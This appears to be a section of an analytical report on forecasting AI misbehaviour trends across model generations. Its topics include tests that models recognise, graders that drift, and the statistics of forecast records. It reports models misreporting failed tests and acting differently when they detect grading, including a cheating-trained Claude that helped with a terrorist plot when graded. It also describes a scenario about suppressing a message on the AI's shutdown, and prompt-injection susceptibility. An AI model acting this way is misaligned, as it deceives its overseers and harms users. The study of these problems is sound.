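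Many graders read this reasoning, which can distort a behavioural trend. Williams and colleagues give their graders the model's full reasoning when they look for misalignment, and warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. In the misreporting example, a grader might look for a thought like "I'll leave the failed test out". After a generation of training like Google's, the grader would find fewer such thoughts even if the summaries were no more honest. Comparing the summary with the task log avoids this problem, because the log records what happened regardless of what the model wrote.

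A developer should measure each important behaviour in at least two ways and never use one of them in training. If the two measures diverge from one model generation to the next, the developer should not trust the one that makes the models look better.

### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because it can affect the measurement even when the developer has changed nothing. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They searched the original model's reasoning for explicit statements that its alignment was being tested. They also looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

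| Source of transcripts | Recognised as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

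GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the tests in every group of traditional tests, including two of OpenAI's own groups that the table leaves out. The giveaways were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while working. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every AIME transcript as a test but showed metagaming in only 1.46% of them, and it is hard to see what harm could come from knowing that a mathematics question is a test. Recognition scores on the traditional tests are also already close to 100%, so they can't show whether awareness of those tests is still growing. Measures based on the models' reasoning can, as long as models keep writing down their thoughts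 about being tested.

The simulated conversations, which replay real users' messages to a new model, did much better. On every measure, their figures were close to those for real use and far below those for the alignment tests. This is probably the strongest argument for using replayed conversations as a measuring instrument, regardless of how well they forecast.

Most people expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. This effect may explain part of the improvement reported in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), where special training cut covert actions by the o3 model from 13% to 0.4% of cases. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have distorted the comparison. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that models' awareness of being tested has already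 influenced the results of alignment tests.

But the bias can also make models look worse in tests than they are in real use. In December 2026 OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the underlying study, in which the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test called "Respecting Warnings" and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

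The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their inputs, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

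Guesses like these could produce a trend on their own. Suppose one generation guesses right in 70% of its attempts. At Hsu and Arnesen's success rates, it will succeed about 50% of the time. If the next generation guesses right in only 40% of its attempts, it will succeed about 38% of the time. The score drops by about 12 percentage points, even though the two models would respond to a warning in the same way if they held the same belief about the test.

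An experiment at Anthropic supports this. Richard Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would help if the prompt said that its answer would be graded and a grader was visible in its environment. A test with obvious grading would have made this model look much worse than it was in ordinary use.

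Awareness evidently does not shift all models' scores by the same amount, since the gap varied by 27 points across Hsu and Arnesen's six models. A constant shift would preserve a trend, but variation this large would hide a fall from 18% to 15%. OpenAI did find that models which scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still somewhat useful for ranking models, though not for checking a fixed limit.

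Awareness is also likely to change from one generation to the next. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that metagaming increased while it was training o3 and newer models to be more capable. Developers should therefore report awareness alongside the misbehaviour rate for every generation. Dropping every run in which the model mentions a test would leave mostly the more convincing scenarios, and a different set of them for each model. A better check is to give each generation the same tasks with and without signs of grading, and to compare test rates with rates in real use whenever those are available.

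### Propensity as a position on a scale

A raw misbehaviour rate depends on the tasks in the test, so replacing some of them can change the rate even if the model's propensity stays the same. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to separate the model's propensity from the effect of the tasks. They place each model's propensity at a point θ on a scale, and give each task an "ideal band" of positions where a model is likely to succeed.

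Their example offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. On a scale where higher numbers mean more aversion to risk, the ideal band for this task runs from −3 to 1. A very risk-seeking model will gamble on the $500, and a slightly risk-averse one will take the $10.

For a band from l to u, with half-width r, the probability of success is

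P = σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)) / σ(a·r)²

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *a* sets how steep the edges are. One σ lowers the chance of success for models below the band, and the other lowers it for models above the band. The division makes success certain at the centre. The formula uses a larger *a* for narrower bands, and a reasonable value for this task is 1.65. With that value, a model at the centre (−1) always succeeds, a model at the upper edge (1) succeeds about 54% of the time, and a model at 2 succeeds about 17% of the time. If a task has no upper edge, the formula becomes the standard one exam designers use for ability.

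Romero-Alvarado and colleagues place a model on the scale by finding the value of θ that makes the model's successes and failures across many tasks most probable. They tried this with four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Positions estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining propensity with capability improved the predictions.

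This would be useful when tasks are replaced. If the bands are right, an old test and a new one should put the same model at the same point on the scale, even if its raw scores differ. But another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned the bands using written guidelines, so the scale itself depends on a grader that can drift. The tasks were also easy multiple-choice questions, chosen so that ability would hardly matter. The held-out tasks tested models whose tendencies the team had deliberately shifted, so the result is not a forecast for a new generation of models.

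### Measuring what changes a model's behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, were interested mainly in what makes a model misbehave more, and less in how often it misbehaves. They built 11 environments, each giving the model an opportunity to do something people would disapprove of. In one, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the AI.

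The team then varied the 12 features independently. Half, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The others included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The team used 628,653 samples to estimate how much each feature changed the odds of misbehaviour. Odds make changes at different levels comparable, since a rise in probability from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds.

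This design removes some instrument problems because it compares each model with itself. If a grader overstates the odds of misbehaviour by the same factor with and without a threat, the error cancels. The original aim of counting misbehaviour would have been hard anyway, because the researchers typically saw none in their first versions of the environments and had to adjust them until some appeared.

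Such adjustment can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers use the same results to choose a test and to draw conclusions from it. Suppose they try 20 wordings of a scenario that threatens the model, with 20 runs of each, and the real rate of misbehaviour is 5% for every wording. There is about a 79% chance that at least one wording will produce a rate of 15% or more by luck. If they pick that wording, remove the threat and run the scenario again, the rate will probably drop back towards 5%, and it will look as though the threat had caused the misbehaviour.

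If a developer searches for tasks on which generation 4 misbehaves and then gives them to generation 5, the new model will tend to look better even if the two are equally bad. This can create a false trend across generations. OpenAI's older tests are open to this problem because they were built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

To avoid tuning their environments to one combination of features and one model, Järviniemi and colleagues tried each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations and models, and kept the changes that raised misbehaviour on average. They think this makes comparisons between features and models fairer. It doesn't make the environments realistic, and they say their results may not carry over to more natural settings.

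They found that strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of misbehaviour, and that the balance did not clearly shift as models became more capable. However, sensitivity to a conflict between the model's goals and people's goals seemed to grow, with especially large effects in the Claude 4.5 models.

Even that trend may be misleading. Much of the Claude effect came from an environment in which a user asks for an email opposing a decision to buy computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misbehaviour. The team read the transcripts and found that the models had often stopped to ask the user for clarification. The same score could therefore represent sabotage in one model and caution in another, which measurement invariance rules out.

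Adding more irrelevant text made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's misbehave less, while Google's hardly changed. A series that began with Meta's models and ended with Anthropic's would therefore show a clean trend in this effect that had nothing to do with capability. Järviniemi and colleagues have more confidence in their results for individual models than in their trends.

### When a frozen test goes stale

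If developers freeze a test, it gradually stops measuring what they care about. OpenAI's December post notes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. New models can also misbehave in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for very long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. But a new test has no history, so a developer that keeps replacing its tests never has a trend.

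The best solution is to run the old and new tests side by side on several generations of models. Suppose the developer in the misreporting example writes a more realistic set of tasks and gives both sets to its last three models. Here are two possible results.

| Generation | Old test | New test, outcome A | New test, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.5% | 32% | 24% |
| 4 | 18% | 25% | 25% |
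| 5 | 16% | 22% | 31% |

In outcome A, the odds of misreporting on the new test are about 1.5 times those on the old one for every generation. The developer can convert the old results and continue the series, though the conversion adds some uncertainty. The trend still holds, but the safety case may fail because the misreporting rate on the more realistic tasks is 22%, above the 20% limit.

In outcome B no conversion will work. The old test shows misreporting falling while the new one shows it rising, perhaps because newer models have got better at recognising the old tasks. The developer should stop relying on the old trend and start again with the trend from the new test, however many forecasts based on the old trend were correct.

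When registering a forecast, the developer should also specify the rules for replacing a test. Otherwise it can wait to see which test gives the better result and declare the other one obsolete. It should score the registered forecast for generation 5 on the old test, as planned, and use the new test only for forecasts made after its introduction.

Overlap requires old models, and the software they used, to remain available. Old models can have abilities that nobody knew about when they were released. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what its written reasoning shows than any model current in October 2026. The test that measures this ability did not exist when the model came out, so a series that began with models released after the test would have missed its highest point.

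## How many successful generations are enough

Suppose a developer keeps its instrument the same, registers a forecast for each new generation and gets five right in a row, which may take years. A forecasting method that fails 40% of the time would still produce such a run about once in 13 tries.

### What an unbroken run shows

In the most favourable case, every forecast has the same chance q of failing, and no result affects another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − q)^n. If q were 50%, a run of five would happen only about 3% of the time, so the run is good evidence that q is lower than that. If q were 30%, it would happen 17% of the time, which is too often to rule 30% out. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failure chance:

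q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 45% after five successes and 26% after ten. Getting it below 5% takes 59.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession is more generous. After n successes in n trials, it puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied this rule to software companies, treating each new product as a trial of the company's development method.

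| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure chance | Laplace's chance that the next one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

Both columns assume independent trials with the same failure chance. Laplace's rule also assumes that before the first trial, every failure chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. It then averages over them, giving more weight to those that make the observed run more likely. Under the same starting assumption, the 95% upper limit after five successes is 39%, close to the 45% calculated without it. So the columns differ mostly because one gives an average and the other an upper limit. The average is useful for betting on the next generation, but a developer trying to show that its method is reliable needs the upper limit.

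A developer could get a better figure by starting with a strong belief that its method works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that one more success would then add very little, because nearly all the confidence would come from that belief. They thought few software companies had the evidence to justify it.

One failure in ten forecasts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 26% to 39%. But some failures are normal. A developer that registers well-calibrated 90% intervals will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time. It would get 59 in a row right about once in 500 tries, so a run that long would be a strong sign that its intervals were too wide.

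### Why ten generations may be worth fewer than two

Successive generations are not independent trials, because a developer usually builds each model with much the same data, methods and staff as the one before. If some unnoticed feature of the training recipe makes the rate of misreporting follow a smooth curve, that feature will help every forecast succeed as long as the developer uses that recipe.

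Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of n independent results has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one result. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The n results are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten successes are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Twenty are worth 1.9, and no number of generations is ever worth more than two. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces ten successes to about five. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for runs of successes, but putting 1.8 into the upper bound raises it from 26% to about 81%.

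A developer with no failures can't estimate ρ from its pass/fail record, but the sizes of its forecast errors can help. If its last five forecasts were all one or two points too low, something probably pushed them all the same way. The developer can also count the recipes it has used. If it made ten generations with only two recipes, and the recipe largely determines whether the trend holds, it has about two independent trials.

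### Which results to count

Measuring more behaviours on the same model doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a change in post-training makes every forecast fail in one generation out of five, and all forecasts succeed in the other four. A developer that forecasts 20 behaviours for its next model will get all 20 right 80% of the time. If it counts them as 20 independent successes, it will estimate that the chance of its next forecasts failing is at most 14%, when it is actually 20%.

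In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect in a model of software development. They asked how sure an assessor could be that a company's process produces fault-free systems at least 90% of the time. In one example, the assessor starts with 5% doubt.

| Earlier systems | Failure-free tests of each | Remaining doubt |
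|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing each system 100 times as much made almost no difference, while testing five times as many systems cut the doubt by a factor of more than 40. These numbers are only illustrative, and Zhao and colleagues think a company is unlikely ever to have 50 similar systems.

Minor releases add a little more evidence than extra behaviours do. Suppose a developer releases three versions of each of its five generations, and results correlate at 0.8 within a generation but not between generations. Each set of three then counts as about 1.15 independent results, so the 15 releases count as fewer than six. Comparing models of different sizes from the same generation helps check whether a trend depends on size, but those models share a training recipe and come from the same point in the developer's history.

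Other developers' models are less closely related to one another, but it's harder to argue that they are evidence about this developer's next model. Zhao and colleagues think a record is most convincing when the same team made all the products in the same way and under similar conditions. Products in a broader group might differ systematically, and the choice of which to include might bias the result. Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody had a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and nobody has one for AI models either.

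Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. AI developers have even more in common, since they train their models on much of the same public text and borrow each other's methods.

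A sensible rule is to count only newly trained generations in the main record, group minor releases with the generation they belong to, and report other developers' results separately. The developer should register this rule before it knows the results. Otherwise it can count a minor release as a new generation if the forecast succeeds and as an update if the forecast fails.

### The width of a trend forecast

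A short record also makes each forecast less precise. Suppose the rate of some behaviour follows a straight line from generation to generation, with random scatter around it. Having fitted the line to n generations, the developer can calculate a 95% prediction interval for generation x:

forecast ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here s is the residual standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between the measured rates and the line. Under the square root, the 1 allows for scatter in the new result, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. That last term grows as the forecast moves away from x̄, the middle of the measured series. The multiplier t is larger when the developer has estimated s from only a few points.

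With five equally spaced generations, x̄ is 3 and the sixth generation is three steps from it, so the last term is 9/10. The square root is √2.1, or 1.45, and t is 3.18, so the interval is ±4.6 residual standard deviations.

| Generations measured | 95% interval for the next one | If s is 3 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±23 s | ±70 points |
| 4 | ±6.8 s | ±20 points |
| 5 | ±4.6 s | ±14 points |
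| 10 | ±2.8 s | ±8 points |
| 20 | ±2.3 s | ±7 points |

If the line predicts a rate of 10% for the next model and the limit is 20%, five generations aren't enough to show that the model will stay within the limit, because the interval reaches 24%. With 20 generations, the interval only reaches 17%, but the calculation still assumes that the trend continues unchanged.

In the misreporting example, the developer registered an interval of 10% to 20%, or ±5 percentage points, after four generations. A straight line fitted to four data points with a scatter of three percentage points would have given a 90% interval of about ±14 percentage points, and the halving curve has an extra parameter to estimate. The developer got a narrower interval only because it largely assumed the shape of the curve.

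### Wide intervals, small steps and weak successes

A developer can make success more likely by registering a wider interval, but each success then counts for less. How much a success counts depends on how much more likely it is if the method works than if it doesn't. Suppose a working method succeeds 95% of the time. If the interval is so wide that a useless method would succeed 90% of the time, each success multiplies the odds that the method works by only 1.06. If the interval is narrow enough that a useless method would succeed 30% of the time, the factor is 3.2. Two independent successes with the narrower interval raise the odds about tenfold, which would take 43 with the wider one.

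The size of the expected change also matters. The developer predicted that misreporting would fall from 18% to 15%. If the rate had stayed at 18%, the result would still have landed between 10% and 20% about 80% of the time, compared with 96% if the halving curve was right. One success therefore favours the curve over no change by a factor of 1.2, and the developer would need 13 successes to reach a factor of ten.

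Using 2,000 tasks instead of 200 would shrink chance variation to less than a percentage point, so the developer could register a narrower interval of 13.4% to 16.6%. The forecast would succeed about 95% of the time if the true rate was 15%, and about 5% of the time if it was still 18%. One such success would provide as much evidence as about 16 successes of the original kind. But extra tasks reduce only the variation that comes from sampling tasks. If training itself makes the rate jump by about three points from one generation to the next, the interval has to stay wide.

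A record of small changes to the model also can't support a forecast across a large change. If each of five generations used twice as much compute as the last, a sixth that uses 100 times as much as the fifth is more than six of the usual steps away. Even if the true trend is a straight line, the prediction interval would be about twice as wide as for the next ordinary step, and the trend would have far more room to bend.

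### What failure-free operation proves about software

Engineers faced the same shortage of evidence when they began using software to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so testers with one copy would typically wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait about 114 years.

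Some engineers hoped that reliability growth models would avoid this problem. These models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix its bugs, then extend the curve, much as a developer extends a behavioural trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six measurements. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the measurements fairly well. When extended, it reached the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

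The line was a poor guide even to the next measurement. It predicted a failure rate of 0.006%, but the prediction interval calculated from those six measurements runs from about 0.00004% to nearly 1%, which is 12 times the last measured rate. By the 24th bug, the interval extends by a factor of about 100 million above and below the predicted rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result for software that has never failed. If the only evidence is that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is about an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first need to observe a billion hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini also warned against relying on gradual improvement. In some large systems, repeated fixes eventually stop improving reliability because a new fix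 is as likely to reduce it as to increase it.

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, allows some components to qualify as "proven in use" based on their operating history. According to Omron, a maker of industrial control equipment, the conditions include adequate collection of failure data, a sufficient statistical basis and an assessment that accounts for how novel the design is.

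According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), a company needs about three million hours without failure to be 95% confident that software fails less than once in a million hours. This is the same bound as for successful forecasts, since 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is close to 3/n when n is large.

Ladkin and Littlewood complain that many companies enter their operating hours into the formula and ignore the conditions for using it. The future inputs must have the same distribution as the past ones, and the company must have detected every failure. It must also rule out hidden influences, which is hard. In one case, a developer assured assessors that its software didn't depend on GPS, but the software soon stopped working properly when the assessors jammed the signal. More hours of operation with a good signal would not have revealed the problem.

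Nuclear regulators give operating history a supporting role. In *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software asks for evidence about the product, the process that produced it and the competence of the staff. It says convincing operating experience may also support the case for existing software, and that its positions apply to AI in nuclear plants too.

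### Combining a record with prior evidence

A new generation of an AI model replaces software that people have already used, so the "proven in use" rules don't fit it well. Conservative Bayesian inference deals with replacements more directly. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor assigns a starting probability to every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as test results arrive, but few assessors can justify so many numbers. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the starting probabilities that give the worst answer while still fitting those beliefs.

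*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which an assessor is 99% sure that an old system fails on at most one use in 1,000, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case chance that it fails on its next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
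| 10,000 | 0.1% |

Before any testing, the worst case is an 11% chance of failure. The assessor sees a 10% chance that the new system is worse than the old one, and has given no reason to think that a worse system would ever work. Ten successful tests rule out most of the possibilities in which the new system fails very often. But no amount of testing can bring the worst case below 0.1%, because the assessor has not claimed a lower chance of failure for the old system.

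Littlewood and colleagues also warn that starting with the old system's probabilities and updating them with the new system's tests gives results that are too optimistic, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The new system might be mediocre where the old one might have been terrible, and a mediocre system is more likely than a terrible one to pass all its tests and then fail in use.

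*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the approach to self-driving vehicles that move to a new setting. In its example, a vehicle has completed 200 scenarios in the new setting without failing. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further evidence from the old setting hardly raises it. The level at which confidence plateaus depends partly on how sure the assessor was, before seeing the scenarios, that the new setting is no harder than the old one.

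A behavioural trend's good record with earlier models supports its forecast for the next model only to the extent that we can argue the models are comparable. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the reliance on prior beliefs explicit, but it can't provide evidence for those beliefs. It also suits rare, serious failures better than misreporting, which happens in 15% of tasks even when the forecast is exactly right.

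Aviation shows how a short record can still be useful. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000 flights, while a successful type of aircraft may eventually make a hundred million or more. But regulators initially need confidence only in perhaps the first six months, when few of the aircraft are in service. Safe operation during that period then supports confidence in the next six months, with a larger fleet.

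### Evidence beyond the main series

The number of successful generations needed depends on how demanding and independent the earlier tests were, how far the next model differs from earlier ones, and how much harm a wrong forecast could do. Five independent successes at predicting large changes within narrow intervals could be better evidence than 20 vague forecasts of models trained with the same recipe. Few developers will produce 59 generations before they need an answer, let alone 59 independent ones, so other sources must supply much of the evidence.

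A developer could estimate s, the residual standard deviation, from a controlled series of smaller models. Scaling laws for loss are fitted to many cheap training runs, and a developer could do something similar for behaviours that smaller models show. Mid-sized models, for example, can do short coding tasks and misreport the results. The developer could train several copies with different random seeds to measure how much the rate of misreporting varies by chance. If the developer already knew s from these runs, its 95% interval after five full-sized generations would shrink from ±4.6 to ±2.8 residual standard deviations, which is as narrow as the interval from ten generations when s has to be estimated from the series itself.

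This works only if full-sized models vary about as much as the smaller ones. The smaller models can also suggest the shape of the curve, but the developer would have to check that shape against at least a few full-sized models, because a curve that fits models of different sizes built at the same time may not fit successive generations.

Data from other developers' models can also help establish the shape of the trend. Suppose an independent body gave the same tasks to five developers' models and found that misreporting fell towards a floor in all five series. A sixth developer would then have a better reason to prefer the halving curve to the parabola than its own four measurements give it. The evidence would be stronger if the five developers used different post-training methods, and weaker if they had all trained on data written by the same model.

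The most useful addition would be a tested mechanism, meaning an explanation for the changing rate that has survived attempts to disprove it. Suppose the developer thinks misreporting has fallen because each generation trained on more tasks in which a grader compared the model's summary with the task log. The developer could train versions of a mid-sized model with none, half and all of those tasks, and register a forecast of each version's misreporting rate. If the rates came out at 40%, 27% and 18% as predicted, the developer would have evidence about the cause without waiting for another generation. It should measure those rates with tasks and a grader that it didn't use in training.

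A mechanism also helps the developer identify which changes to worry about. If the comparison tasks explain the fall in misreporting, a new generation trained on fewer of them should misreport more often, even though the old curve points down. The developer could register that forecast too. If it came true, it would be much better evidence for the mechanism than another small fall in misreporting, because the curve would have predicted the opposite.

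## When the next model breaks the trend

Training the next generation on fewer comparison tasks is only one of the ways in which a developer can end its own trend.

### The same causes have to keep working

The misreporting curve shows how the rate fell across four measurements, but not why. Anyone who extends it assumes that whatever lowered the rate between earlier generations will keep working the same way. Every extrapolation depends on this assumption, and successful forecasts test it only for the period in which the causes stayed in place.

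A new training method can remove a cause of the behaviour or add one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra links the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI made these changes together, so outsiders can't tell which ones mattered or whether OpenAI will keep those for the next model.

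New tools can give a model new ways to misbehave. If the sixth generation can hand parts of a task to other agents, it has to report on work it never saw, which no earlier generation had to do.

Greater autonomy can break a trend even if the model's tendencies stay the same. Suppose the fifth generation misreports 16% of tasks that take five hours, and each hour of work carries the same independent risk. It would then misreport something on 75% of 40-hour tasks (1 − 0.84^8). The misreporting rate on the developer's 200 old tasks would not change.

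The developer may also train directly against the behaviour, for instance by penalising every misleading summary, and then the old trend no longer holds.

### Eleven tasks on which larger models did worse

Trends in what models can do have also reversed, and the best-documented reversals come from models that are now several years old. The Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Entrants submitted test questions with results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by finding a quirk of one model family. Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes.

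In one winning task, Memo Trap, the model has to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models have learned the saying better and more often write "fonder". On most of the winning tasks, performance fell with size in the majority of model families, so the trends had passed a held-out test. But the held-out models were other developers' models of roughly the same scale, so the test did not show whether the trends would continue in larger models.

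Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran that test with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling, with performance continuing to fall as models grew. On six, performance fell and then recovered, making the trend U-shaped, and on the remaining task it rose throughout.

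| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | U-shaped | Perfect |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid logical argument | U-shaped | Nearly perfect |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying differently | U-shaped | Worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Inverse | Good |
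| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Inverse | Mixed |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Improved | Nearly perfect |

A forecaster who had extended the contest's trends would therefore have got the direction wrong on seven of the 11 tasks. But the recovery was often small, and on four of the six U-shaped tasks, including Memo Trap, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The test also included only four sizes of PaLM, so a U shape could depend on a single model.

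Accuracy on the Hindsight Neglect task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% with GPT-4, so extrapolating from the first four models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. The prompt gives the model ten examples in which people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost. It then asks whether someone was right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which happened to win. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake. But McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the earlier models, and OpenAI disclosed too little about it to tell.

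Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor, such as judging a bet by its outcome, and become consistently wrong. The largest models can do the real task. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that adding one worked example to the prompt turned all four remaining inverse trends flat or U-shaped, so those trends depended partly on the prompt.

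The opposite reversal is more worrying for safety, because a developer that sees a behaviour improve with size may expect it to keep improving. McKenzie and colleagues found an inverted U in the Prompt Injection task, where the model has to copy out a sentence containing an instruction without obeying it. Performance improved up to about 10^21 training operations, as models learned to copy, and then worsened as they became better at following instructions.

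McKenzie and colleagues expected this vulnerability to keep growing with scale unless developers changed how they trained models. Developers have since done so. OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker, and reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions in one set of tests, up from 96.23%. These tests differ from the contest's, so the figures can't be added to the earlier trend. But the prediction that scale alone would make models more vulnerable is no longer much use for models that developers train to resist these attacks.

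### How often task scores follow a smooth curve

Entrants for the prize were looking for strange trends, so their results can't show how common such trends are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined 46 ordinary tasks from an earlier study. Many researchers assume that task scores improve linearly with a simple transformation of the model's loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) closely fitted that pattern. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

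Small changes to the set-up could make a trend appear or disappear. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean line in another, which used many of the same kinds of training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a test called BoolQ, one study found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the study with a wider range found one. A developer with four similar model generations could miss a trend in the same way.

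The 39% is the share of tasks in one collection that fitted one kind of curve, not the chance that a forecast will come true. Lourie and colleagues measured how well the curve fitted models that already existed, and they allow that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

Some of that hope has been borne out, though for loss rather than task scores. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that scaling laws often look unreliable in small models because researchers haven't tuned the models properly. They fitted a law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million, about eight times larger than any in the fit. The result depended heavily on how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size:

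| Combinations tried | Scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Still not reliable enough to estimate |
| 64 | Clear but imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. About 7.9% of the combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings may therefore get a poor small model and a decent large one, and mistake the difference for an effect of scale.

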